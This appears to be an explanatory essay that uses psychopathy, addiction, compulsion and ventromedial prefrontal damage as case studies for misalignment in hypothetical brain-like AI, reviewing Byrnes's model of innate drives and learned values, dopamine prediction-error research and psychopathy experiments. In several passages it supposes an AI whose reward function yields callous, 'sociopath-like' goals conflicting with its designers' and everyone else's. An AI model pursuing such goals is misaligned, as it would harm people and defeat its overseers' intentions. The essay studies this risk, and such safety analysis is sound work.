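# Psychopathy, addiction, compulsion and prefrontal damage as case studies of misalignment in brain-like AI

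## Innate drives, learned values and where they can separate

In AI safety research, misalignment means a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers intended. Some psychiatric and neurological conditions seem to involve a similar mismatch. Psychopathy is a disputed personality construct marked by callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial behavior. A person who fits it may know how much an act will hurt someone but feel little reason to hold back. People with an addiction keep taking a drug that many of them want to give up. People with compulsions feel driven to repeat acts, such as washing or checking, that they judge excessive or useless. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can say which of two choices is better and then take the other one.

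Psychopathy, addiction, compulsion and prefrontal damage interest researchers who expect future AI to share the brain's basic design. In each condition, motivation goes wrong while much of the person's intelligence stays intact, and these researchers worry that roughly the same could happen in machines. A finding about patients applies to a machine only to the extent that their motivation systems are alike, and judging that requires some model of how motivation works.

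### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, offers such a model in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) first published in 2022 and revised again in 2026. The third post, *Two subsystems*, sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime, much as a neural network with random initial settings produces useless output before training.

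Byrnes estimates that more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume starts without content and has to learn it. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem and includes in it the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the striatum (a deeper structure central to learning from reward) and the amygdala (a small structure with a large role in fear). It is not a blank slate, because it has innate features such as its learning rules and large-scale wiring plan. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, and genes lay down most of its wiring.

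Some steering circuits trigger behavior directly. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects straight to another circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed first. Other steering circuits train the Learning Subsystem by sending it reward and other signals. According to Byrnes, differences in those signals explain why a squirrel ends up burying nuts and a human ends up chasing status, although the cortex of each runs a vaguely similar learning algorithm.

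This picture does not yet explain how innate circuits can respond to learned concepts. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed as soon as they make a mistake in front of someone whose work they admire. The hypothalamus has no representation of a colleague or of professional respect. The cortex built up those concepts over years, and the genes could not have specified in advance which neurons would hold them. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the Learning Subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Their predictions reduce a complicated thought to simple signals that innate circuits can use. His earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward) describes someone who thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned predictor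 signals that salt is on its way. The brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, rewards the thought only if salt is low.

All of this is one researcher's synthesis. The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to it but calls it "far from validated in its details". As support, the essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolved, species-specific instructions to be stored. The finding fits his account, but these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those functions alone.

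Byrnes's boldest claim is that the whole cortex learns from scratch, and many people disagree. His second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains innate modules; Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program; and people who think evolution gave the cortex something like pretraining. Studies of newborns have not settled the question. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a newborn who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating or just reacting to something interesting, and even a day-old infant may have learned something in the womb. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is weak evidence, because he is judging his own explanations.

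Byrnes's model also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 70s in which newer layers of brain grew on top of a reptilian core. He admits this but answers that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had both a simple learner and a simple steering system. His answer avoids the triune brain's mistaken evolutionary history, but it doesn't show that he has drawn the border between the two systems in the right place. In 2024 he moved that border, taking a region called the pallidum out of the Learning Subsystem.

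The comparison with patients can work even if Pinker is right that the cortex has innate modules. The brain would still have signals that make pain bad without learning, learned estimates of what leads to pain, and choices that depend on those estimates.

### How a drive becomes a value

An innate drive is a response, fixed largely by the genes, that makes some states rewarding or aversive without learning, as hunger and pain do. Primary reward is the signal that innate drives send to the learning system; in an AI the reward function does that job. Learned value is the estimate, acquired by experience, of how good a situation, thought or action is. The usual account of how learned value grows out of primary reward rests on the reward prediction error, written δ:

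δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent has just been in and s′ the one it has moved into, V is the learned value of each, and r is the reward obtained on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than the old estimate, δ is positive; if worse, negative. The agent then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

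V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth r = 1 follows, and then nothing more happens, so V(s′) = 0. Let α be 0.5 and let the light's value start at 0. On the first trial, δ is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second, δ is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. On the third, δ is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875. By the eleventh trial, δ is about 0.001, so the juice produces almost no further learning, even though it is still worth 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is about −1 and the light's value drops by half.

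A tone played before the light brings no juice itself, so r = 0, but it leads to the light, which has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the first error is 0.9, and the tone's value climbs towards 0.9 over repeated trials. In this way, value spreads backwards from primary rewards to things that genes don't directly make rewarding, such as banknotes. If an experience kept δ above zero however often it recurred, it would push V up without limit. David Redish based a 2004 model of addiction on that possibility.

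*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea that brains do this to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague about neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in their macaque experiments fired more at an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a delayed reward produces a dip in firing when it was due and a burst when it arrives.

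Those are correlations, but Steinberg and colleagues supplied causal evidence in rats in 2013, using an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food perfectly, an animal learns nothing about a second cue presented with it, because there is no prediction error to learn from. When the experimenters artificially activated dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the second cue anyway.

Later findings on dopamine fit the equations less well. Dopamine neurons are a mixed population, and many do not behave like error signals. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that carry no value. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the equations in *Duration between rewards controls the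 rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught two groups of 19 mice that a brief tone meant sugar water, and the groups differed only in the wait between trials. Mice needed 94 trials on average to learn with a one-minute wait and about nine with a ten-minute wait, so both groups took about the same total time. A modeller can fit this by making α ten times larger for the second group, but the standard equation does not explain why α should differ.

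Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward triggers a backward search for what came before it. Qian and colleagues designed a task to distinguish this model from prediction error, and interpreted their results as favouring prediction error. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that Qian and colleagues overlooked how animals generalise between cues that lead to the same reward.

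Engineers have used the equations to build agents since the 1980s, and none of this affects that use. But any clinical argument of the form "dopamine is the error signal, and this disorder disturbs dopamine" rests on a premise that neuroscientists still dispute.

The last ingredient is planning, which uses a learned model of the world to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. For example, someone who has stubbed a toe on a chair moves the chair. In the type of agent that Byrnes's essay on desires describes, the planner can't use the reward function to evaluate imagined futures, so it relies on estimates learned from past rewards. If those estimates are bad, even an excellent planner will pursue the wrong thing. The estimates can also conflict, because the crude learning rule gives credit to whatever the agent had in mind when the prediction error occurred. The same course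 of action can then seem attractive when the agent thinks of it in one way and repellent when it thinks of it in another.

### Brain-like AI

A brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI that learns throughout its life by reinforcement, plans with a learned model of the world, and has a reward function that plays the role of innate drives. Byrnes holds that everything such a system wants would come from that function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the announcement of the 2026 revision, he gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model, and says it would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

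Programmers could put anything they liked in the reward function. *Two subsystems* divides the options into three kinds: drives that intelligence itself may need, such as curiosity; other human drives, including the social ones, whose absence prompts the comparison with psychopathy; and drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to choose the third kind because such drives are easy to write and would work well for a while.

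Unlike brain-like AI, language models first learn by predicting human text, and developers now also train them by reinforcement. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that these models' abilities come almost entirely from predicting text, and that an AI which imitates people picks up some of their decency as well as their skills. A reader objected in the comments that reinforcement makes up a growing share of training, so older findings about where the abilities come from may not hold for long. This is a fair objection, and it makes the difference between language models and brain-like AI a matter of degree. A language model that gets much of its behaviour from reinforcement is closer to brain-like AI than one that gets it from imitation. But language models generally stop learning when training ends, whereas a brain-like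 AI would keep learning.

### Where the system can break

A hungry person at a desk remembers a good bakery and walks there. Hunger makes food rewarding, and past visits have given the bakery a high learned value. The person goes because that value is higher than the value of staying.

A fault could lie in an innate drive, in the values learned from it, or in the link between those values and action. Someone who never felt hunger would have no reason to learn where the bakeries are. Someone with normal hunger could learn to value a bakery far more than its bread justifies. A third person, with normal hunger and accurate learned values, could want the bread, think of the bakery and still not go. An AI could go wrong at the same points: its reward function could be badly chosen, its learned values could misrepresent a well-chosen reward function, or its values could fail to govern its actions.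 In software, an engineer can find these as separate pieces of code and data, but in a living brain they overlap, so any sorting of the clinical conditions is provisional.

| Condition | Likeliest place of the fault | Why it may lie elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Drives: social drives weak or missing | Poor learning from punishment could produce much the same adult |
| Addiction | Learning: the drug pushes learned value too high | Drugs also act as primary rewards, and long use may turn drug-taking into habit |
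| Compulsion | Control of action: the act goes on against the person's judgement | An innate alarm that will not switch off would be a fault in the drives |
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Control of action: learned values no longer reach the choice | The damage may have destroyed the values, or the ability to revise them |

Failures of control are almost impossible to describe in Byrnes's vocabulary. He treats it as almost tautological that a properly working brain picks the more desirable of two available plans. On his usage, people who say they exercised without wanting to must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. By the same reasoning, a woman who washes her hands for the fortieth time today wanted to wash them. That may be true in a sense, but then "desirable" just means "what she did", which leaves no way to ask whether she acted against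 her values. To claim that someone's values have lost control of her actions, one needs a measure of value that does not come from the actions themselves, such as what she says on reflection or what she chooses when she can bind herself in advance.

### Misaligned by whose standard

A machine is misaligned when it departs from its designers' intentions. People have no designers, so misalignment in a person has to be judged by another standard. That standard might be what evolution favors (loosely, leaving the most descendants), the person's own considered wishes, or the wishes of other people.

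A couple decides, after years of thought, to have no children, and uses contraception. In terms of evolutionary fitness, their drives have misfired badly, because sex is still rewarding but no longer leads to children. The couple sees nothing wrong by their own standard, and their friends have no complaint, but the couple's parents are unhappy because they wanted grandchildren.

Evolution seems most like the AI designer here because it set the rewards, and it did so under a similar constraint. Byrnes points out that the genome cannot attach a reward to the idea of having many descendants, because if a person ever acquires that idea, it sits in neurons that the genes could not have specified in advance. The genes instead reward food, warmth, play and company, and pursuing these can stop leading to reproduction when circumstances change. The likeness ends there, since evolution had no intentions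 and people don't owe it obedience.

The choice of standard affects what we can learn from each condition. A person with psychopathic traits may be content while others object to how they behave. People fear a similar conflict with AI, in which an agent is content with goals that conflict with everyone else's. Addiction and compulsion more often involve a conflict within one person, who acts against their own considered wishes, though not everyone with an addiction wants to stop. An AI could have that kind of inner conflict and still do what its designers want, or be dangerous without having any. After prefrontal damage, the natural standard is the patient's own stated judgement of which choice is better, but this works only if the patient means it.

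### Patients as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control, such as a stroke or a rare gene, changes something in some people but not others, and researchers compare the two groups. They look for a dissociation, in which one ability is lost and another remains, because this suggests that the two depend on different parts of the brain. A single dissociation can mislead, since the lost ability may have been the more demanding one, which damage almost anywhere would have impaired first. Finding another patient with the reverse pattern establishes a double dissociation, which removes most of that worry.

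Byrnes uses such cases in *Two subsystems* to argue that general intelligence does not require human social drives. He cites SM, a woman without an amygdala who, in his description, more or less lacks negative social emotions, and "high-functioning sociopaths", his term for people who can answer questions about ethics correctly but are not moved by the answers. One clear case is enough to show that something is unnecessary for intelligence, so the argument is stronger than it may seem from so few examples. But part of the evidence is Byrnes's own acquaintance with a couple of people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, and being acquainted with such people, however many, cannot show which drive is missing, or whether a drive is missing at all.

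Answering questions like that requires control over the cause, and studies of patients allow very little. Burke and colleagues could give two groups of mice identical trials and vary only the wait. In patients, the damage from a stroke or tumour does not follow the borders between brain areas, and it can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. The rest of the brain then adapts, so a patient's behaviour a year later reflects that adaptation as well as the injury.

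Many people with an addiction also have depression or use more than one drug. Because of this comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one person, researchers who compare them with healthy volunteers cannot tell which difference goes with which condition. The samples are also unrepresentative, because they are drawn from people who reach clinics and prisons.

Development may be the most serious complication. Someone who loses a brain area at fifty has decades of learned values, some of which may survive the loss of whatever first produced them. Someone who lacked a drive from birth has spent a lifetime learning without it and drawing different reactions from parents, teachers and friends. An infant's brain can also sometimes recover fully from damage that would disable an adult. With an artificial agent, a researcher can delete one term from the reward function, train again from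 the beginning and see what changes, although a machine that shows a patient's symptom need not share its cause. Human development can't be rerun this way, which is a particular problem for studying psychopathy because callous traits can show early in life and there is usually no earlier, unaffected period to compare with adulthood.

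## Psychopathy: understanding other people without being moved by them

The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the DSM-5-TR, does not list psychopathy as a disorder. Researchers usually define it by a score on psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, usually reads their file as well, and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 traits. In the United States, a total of 30 or more out of 40 counts as psychopathy. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) report in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* that 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners and about 1 per cent of the general population reach that score.

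The traits fall into two groups, or factors. Factor 1 covers how people treat others and what they feel, including superficial charm, grandiosity, deceit, and a lack of remorse or empathy. Factor 2 covers impulsive and irresponsible living, poor self-control, and antisocial behaviour going back to adolescence. Because the total adds the two factors together, people with the same score can be very different. Someone could score zero on five traits, including lack of empathy and lack of remorse, and still reach 30 with the maximum on the other fifteen. That would be unusual, since the traits tend to occur together, but a "psychopathic group" in an experiment is always somewhat mixed. The cut-off is also a convention, because psychopathic traits vary by degree across the population and people who score 29 are not a different kind of person from those who score 31.

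The DSM does list antisocial personality disorder, which is defined mostly by conduct: repeated rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility that began in childhood. Chang and colleagues report that half to two-thirds of male prisoners meet the criteria, so at least half of the men who meet them would score below 30 on the PCL-R. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025) point out in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* that a person can have the disorder without lacking empathy, having an inflated view of themselves or being superficially charming.

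Autistic people often find it hard to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, an ability that psychologists call cognitive empathy. Most accounts of psychopathy place the difficulty in affective empathy, or sharing the feeling. If each group had only its own difficulty, this would be a double dissociation, but brain scans show a less clear separation. Sun and colleagues, in *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, scanned 19 male offenders with high psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 other men while they watched happy, angry and disgusted faces and listened to laughter and crying. In brain areas for movement and bodily sensation, the offenders responded more weakly than the comparison men to almost everything, while the autistic men responded more weakly only to laughter and disgusted faces. *The relationship between psychopathy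 and autism*, a review of such studies, reports that the offenders' one normal response was to crying. This is surprising, because a person without affective empathy would be expected not to respond to someone else's crying.

### Modelling other minds

Psychopathy interests AI researchers because of the claim that people with it can model other people's minds without automatically being moved by what others think or feel. The evidence that they can model other minds is fairly good. Chang and colleagues found no study in which adults with psychopathy, or young people with similar callous traits, did worse than others at working out what someone believes or intends.

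People with psychopathy get mixed results on tests of working out what others feel. They usually manage when the material is simple, such as a cartoon of a few frames. But Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharp and Vanwoerden in which adolescents with callous traits watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party and were worse than others at judging what the guests felt. In another, by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, adults with psychopathy could say what one character loved but had trouble when they also had to keep track of what a second character loved. Real life is more like the dinner party than the cartoon, so the claim that people with psychopathy read others perfectly is exaggerated.

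In 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested 106 men from a high-security prison to see whether psychopathic people take another person's point of view when nobody asks them to. On each trial, a prisoner saw a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure standing in it. The figure faced either all the dots or only some of them. The prisoner had to say either how many dots he could see or how many the figure could see.

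Suppose he sees two dots and the figure sees one. Most people are slower to say "two" than when the figure also sees two, as if they couldn't help counting from its position as well. Psychologists call this altercentric interference. Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores showed less of it, but their own view interfered with reporting the figure's view to the same extent whatever their score. Men with less altercentric interference also tended to have more assault charges. *Thinking about Others' Minds* summarises Drayton and colleagues' suggestion that these men take another person's perspective only when it helps them reach a goal, which may spare them from dwelling on the harm they do.

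The dot task may not measure perspective-taking at all, which is a serious problem for this reading. Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, cite evidence that an arrow, which has no perspective, slows people down just as much as a human figure does. Langton (2018), in *I Don’t See It Your Way*, replaced the figure with photographs and then with a real person in the room. Observers slowed down as usual, even when barriers stood between the person and the dots. Laurie Santos, who co-wrote the prison study, also co-wrote *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018), which found the interference equally strong with and without a social element.

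If the sceptics are right, a figure or an arrow just pulls attention to one side of the room, and Drayton's high scorers were harder to distract, which would have no bearing on empathy. This explanation fits the other half of the result less well, because men who are good at ignoring irrelevant things should also ignore their own view when they have to report the figure's, and the high scorers didn't. But nobody can count the dots the figure sees without looking at the room, so perhaps nobody can ignore their own view.

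### Feeling on request

The dot task involves no emotion. Meffert and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing affective empathy in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*. They scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people. Participants watched video clips of emotional interactions between hands. They also experienced similar interactions themselves, so that the researchers could identify which brain regions to look at. The offenders activated those regions less than the comparison group did while watching the clips. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the clips, most of the difference went away.

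In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat (2018) asked whether the same was true of people's own emotions. They argue that most earlier experiments had shown only that people with psychopathy do not react normally, not that they cannot. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more, while showing them pictures of things like snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Before each picture, they told participants to watch naturally, to increase whatever emotion the picture produced, or to decrease it.

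When they just watched, the high scorers showed weaker responses than the other groups in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the left insula, a region active during pain and other strong feelings. When they tried to increase their emotion, no region showed a weaker response than in the other groups, but they needed that effort to reach the level low scorers reached without trying.

Effort also activates the brain, so increased activity when people are asked to feel more does not prove that they did. Shane and Groat checked this by comparing attempts to increase emotion with attempts to decrease it, which should take similar effort. The insula and amygdala were more active during attempts to increase emotion, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Effort is probably part of the explanation, because trying to decrease an emotion also produced more activity than just watching.

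Participants' own ratings are harder to interpret. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they said they felt, even about pictures they had simply watched. Perhaps the high scorers felt as much as the other participants while their brains reacted less, or they gave the answers they thought were normal. With only 15 high scorers, Shane and Groat could also have missed a real difference.

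The two experiments suggest that people with psychopathy have a working capacity for empathy that they seldom use. A larger study from the same year as Meffert's suggests otherwise. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more, 40 scored 20 or less and 44 scored in between. The men looked at pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. In some blocks the researchers told them to imagine this happening to themselves, and in others to someone else.

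When the high scorers imagined the injury as their own, they showed the usual pattern of activity for pain, and their right anterior insula was more active than that of the low scorers. When they imagined the injury happening to someone else, their insula was less active. The amygdala's response to another's injury also fell as Factor 1 scores rose (correlation −0.26). These men were explicitly told to think about another person, which according to Meffert and colleagues should have removed most of the difference, but their response was still weak.

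The results may differ because the instructions were worded differently. Meffert and colleagues told people to feel with someone, and Shane and Groat told them to increase a feeling. Decety and colleagues told them to imagine that an injury was happening to someone else, which a person can do without feeling anything. If that is right, people with psychopathy can respond when asked to feel, but thinking about the other person is not enough to trigger that response. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different pictures and comparison groups.

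Decety and colleagues also found that the high scorers had more activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to expected rewards, when they imagined someone else in pain. They suggest that some of these men may have found the thought pleasant. The correlation with Factor 1 was only 0.21, so the scores accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation. Activity in this region is also weak evidence of pleasure, because it can have other causes. The men's strong response to their own pain calls for similar caution. Decety and colleagues note that the "pain" network seems to react to any striking event, so the scans don't show how much an injury would have bothered these men.

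### Learning from punishment

Psychopathy also seems to involve a difficulty with no obvious connection to other people. In *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) gave 19 people with psychopathy and 21 comparison participants a simple game. Eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each, for a total of 80 trials. The player could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Someone who pressed every time would end up with nothing, because the gains and losses cancelled out. To win, players had to learn which numbers lost points and not press for them, which psychologists call passive avoidance.

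The players with psychopathy pressed for losing numbers more often than the comparison group. The size of a gain affected how both groups played, but the size of a loss affected only the comparison group. The players with psychopathy pressed for the numbers with the largest losses about as readily as for those with small losses.

The simplest explanation is that losing hurt them less. A related one is that it hurt just as much but they learned from it more slowly. We can tell these apart with the learning rule V ← V + αδ, where δ in this game is the points obtained minus the points expected. If pressing the key has an appeal of its own worth 300 points, players give up on a number only when its learned value falls below −300.

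With a learning rate of 0.5, a single press is enough to stop players from choosing any of the three losing numbers again. With a rate of 0.1, they need six presses to give up on the number that loses 700, three for the one that loses 1,400 and two for the one that loses 2,000. Slow learners therefore make more mistakes, but they still make the fewest on the worst number, unlike Blair's players with psychopathy. If players instead learn at the normal rate but each loss feels only a tenth as bad, none of the learned values falls to −300, and they keep pressing for all three. Blair's result therefore looks more like the effect of weak feeling than of slow learning.

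Some physical evidence also suggests weak feeling. In *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, researchers measured prisoners' heart rates during a similar task. They predicted that those with psychopathy would have higher rates after punishment, but found lower ones.

But players who noticed that they had lost, without taking in how much, would also treat all the losing numbers alike. Joseph Newman and his colleagues have argued for decades that people with psychopathy have this kind of problem with attention, and that once they are pursuing a goal, they fail to take in information that doesn't bear on it, including signs that they should stop. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) tested 60 white male prisoners on two versions of a task, one in which they could win or lose money and one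 in which they could only lose it. The prisoners with psychopathy did worse than the others only in the first version. If losing money simply hurt them less, they should have done worse at avoiding losses in both.

This is a good argument, but it may not hold for every punishment. Newman and Kosson cite a 1970 experiment by Schmauk in which people with psychopathy were worse than others at avoiding electric shocks but not at avoiding the loss of money. Perhaps shocks bothered them less than they bothered other people, while losing money bothered them just as much. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the strong response Decety's prisoners showed when they imagined their own injuries, though imagining a trapped finger is very different from getting a shock.

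A third possibility is that Blair's players were not trying to get as many points as possible. A bored prisoner might press the key just to make something happen, and the experimenter would count some of those presses as errors. But the players with psychopathy did respond to the size of the gains, so they must have cared about points to some extent, and Newman and Kosson found a similar problem when the stakes were real money. This explanation works only if the players cared about winning and not much about losing, which is hardly different from saying that losing hurt them less.

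Computer models haven't settled the matter. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes a model that reproduced the performance of offenders with psychopathy by weakening the link between a cue and its punishment. Another model, based on attention, correctly predicted that competing cues would have less effect on more psychopathic people.

Blair's famous result may also be less secure than it seems. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013) used the same task to compare non-offenders with two groups of male offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, one with psychopathy and one without. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors than the non-offenders, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The size of the loss had no significant effect on any group, including the non-offenders.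 If ordinary players can ignore the size of a loss, ignoring it is only a weak sign of psychopathy. The tendency to make more errors was not specific to psychopathy either.

### Theories of the cause

Blair's theory was originally about violence, and it described a missing or weak innate drive. In many people, seeing someone in distress triggers a reaction that interrupts aggression. In the version that Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues describe, fearful or pained faces stimulate the amygdala, which can trigger freezing through the hypothalamus and brainstem. Blair's *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* adds an account of learning. When a child hits another child and makes him cry, the child who hit him finds the crying unpleasant. After this happens enough times, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself. A child who isn't bothered by crying doesn't learn this, however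 clever he is and however often his parents explain that hitting is wrong.

In the terms used for artificial agents, another person's distress is a negative primary reward, and dislike of hurting people is a value learned from it. The theory predicts that people with psychopathy should respond weakly to other people's distress but normally to threats against themselves. This fits well with Decety's study, where prisoners responded strongly when they imagined their own injuries and weakly when they imagined someone else's. It does not fit with Sun's study, where offenders responded normally to crying.

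The points game doesn't either, since no one is in distress when a number loses the player 700 points. Blair later proposed a broader theory, the Integrated Emotion Systems model, in which the amygdala has trouble connecting many kinds of events with bad outcomes. This theory explains the game but gives up the narrow prediction. If people with psychopathy are bad at learning from any punishment, we don't need a separate social drive to explain their indifference to victims.

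An older theory says that people with psychopathy have unusually weak fear or low arousal in general. David Lykken argued that a child who feels little fear will learn little from threats and scolding. Some versions add that under-aroused people seek excitement because ordinary life bores them. The theory predicts weak responses to any threat, especially threats to oneself. Shane and Groat list a good deal of evidence for this: people with psychopathy startle less, sweat less when they expect punishment, and learn more slowly to fear a signal that precedes something unpleasant.

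Shane and Groat's own results do not support the strong form of the theory, that the person cannot react. Their high scorers could react when they tried, and even when they only watched, their amygdala responses were no weaker than other people's. Decety's results for imagined injury to oneself also count against the strong form.

Both theories explain why someone might not mind hurting people, but not why someone might enjoy it. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 people online about their psychopathic traits and what they enjoyed in their dealings with others. The more psychopathic people were, the more they agreed with statements like "I enjoy embarrassing others" (a correlation of 0.70 for statements of this kind) and the less they agreed with ones like "I enjoy treating others fairly" (−0.45). Foulkes and colleagues conclude that social rewards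 are partly reversed in psychopathy, so that cruelty is pleasant and kindness is not.

The correlation of 0.70 is very high for this kind of research, probably in part because the two questionnaires overlap. One measures callousness, and the other measures whether people enjoy being callous. Still, if cruelty is rewarding, some people with psychopathy should go out of their way to hurt others even when they have nothing else to gain, whereas Blair's original account predicts that they would leave others alone in that case.

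Enjoyment of admiration was almost unrelated to the total score (0.05). In a second study, with 110 people, Foulkes and colleagues compared how quickly participants responded for money and for the Facebook "Like" symbol. People with more manipulative traits were relatively faster for the "Like". Foulkes and colleagues speculate that such people value admiration because admirers are easier to use. People with psychopathic traits do not seem indifferent to what others think of them, which suggests they have at least some social drives.

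### Whether psychopathy is one condition

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen disputes an assumption behind everything so far, that people with high PCL-R scores have something in common. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked: The Rise and Fall of a Dangerous Diagnosis*, he argues that psychopathy is a zombie idea, one that scientists have kept using long after the evidence refuted it. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes him as saying that nearly every claim about it has been "either thoroughly refuted or failed to find empirical support". Larsen also says that people with the diagnosis perform like anyone else in experiments on empathy, and that measurements of skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity do not show shallow emotions.

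Many people with psychopathy do well on tests of what other people think. But it is too strong to claim that their brain activity doesn't differ from other people's. Meffert, Decety, and Shane and Groat all found differences when participants watched without special instructions or imagined someone else's pain. Critics can fairly say that these differences are small and depend on the task.

Cooperman, a journalist, replies that the tests may be too simple to tell real empathy from a good imitation, and doubts that many true psychopaths volunteer and answer candidly. Both are reasonable worries about any one experiment, but they are a weak defence of the diagnosis because they could be used to explain away any negative result. Cooperman also points out that Larsen's view is not very comforting, because if these people have a normal capacity to feel for others, then those who do terrible things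 knew what their victims felt and could have stopped.

The brain research supports Larsen's case better. Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, reviewed 118 imaging studies and found no consensus. Several research teams reported a smaller amygdala in psychopathy, and one reported a larger one. Findings on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, ranged from a volume that increased with the degree of psychopathy to a volume reduced by 13 per cent. Johanson and colleagues still conclude that core psychopathic traits appear to involve the limbic system, a set of regions that includes the amygdala. But their tables list abnormalities in almost every major part of the brain, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against a brain-based account.

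Defenders of the research reply that the results conflict because the total score lumps different people together. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues reviewed 66 articles and found that the two sides of psychopathy can go with opposite patterns of brain activity. Cold, manipulative traits tend to go with a weak response to signs of distress, and hot-tempered, impulsive traits with a strong response to threats and provocation. A researcher who averages the two may find no effect, or only the pattern of whichever kind was more common in that prison. Even so, Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues say that studies do not consistently find a weak amygdala response.

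*Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards that separates the traits more finely. They gave questionnaires to 300 adults with an average age of about 20. Callous people reported sharing others' feelings less and caring less about them. Antisocial people reported more trouble seeing things from another's point of view. Differences in empathy accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in callousness but only 8 per cent of the variation in antisocial traits. The first figure has the same weakness as Foulkes's correlation, because a questionnaire on callousness partly measures empathy. The second figure is more informative and suggests that most antisocial behaviour, at least outside prison, has little to do with a lack of empathy.

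If this reply is right, much of the research still stands, but we can no longer assume that psychopathy is one condition with one cause. The other common defence is that high scores predict reoffending. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues note that, among people with antisocial personality disorder, psychopathic traits are a stronger predictor of reoffending. But the PCL-R gives points for a criminal history, and a long criminal record is itself a reason to expect more crimes, whether or not the person lacks empathy.

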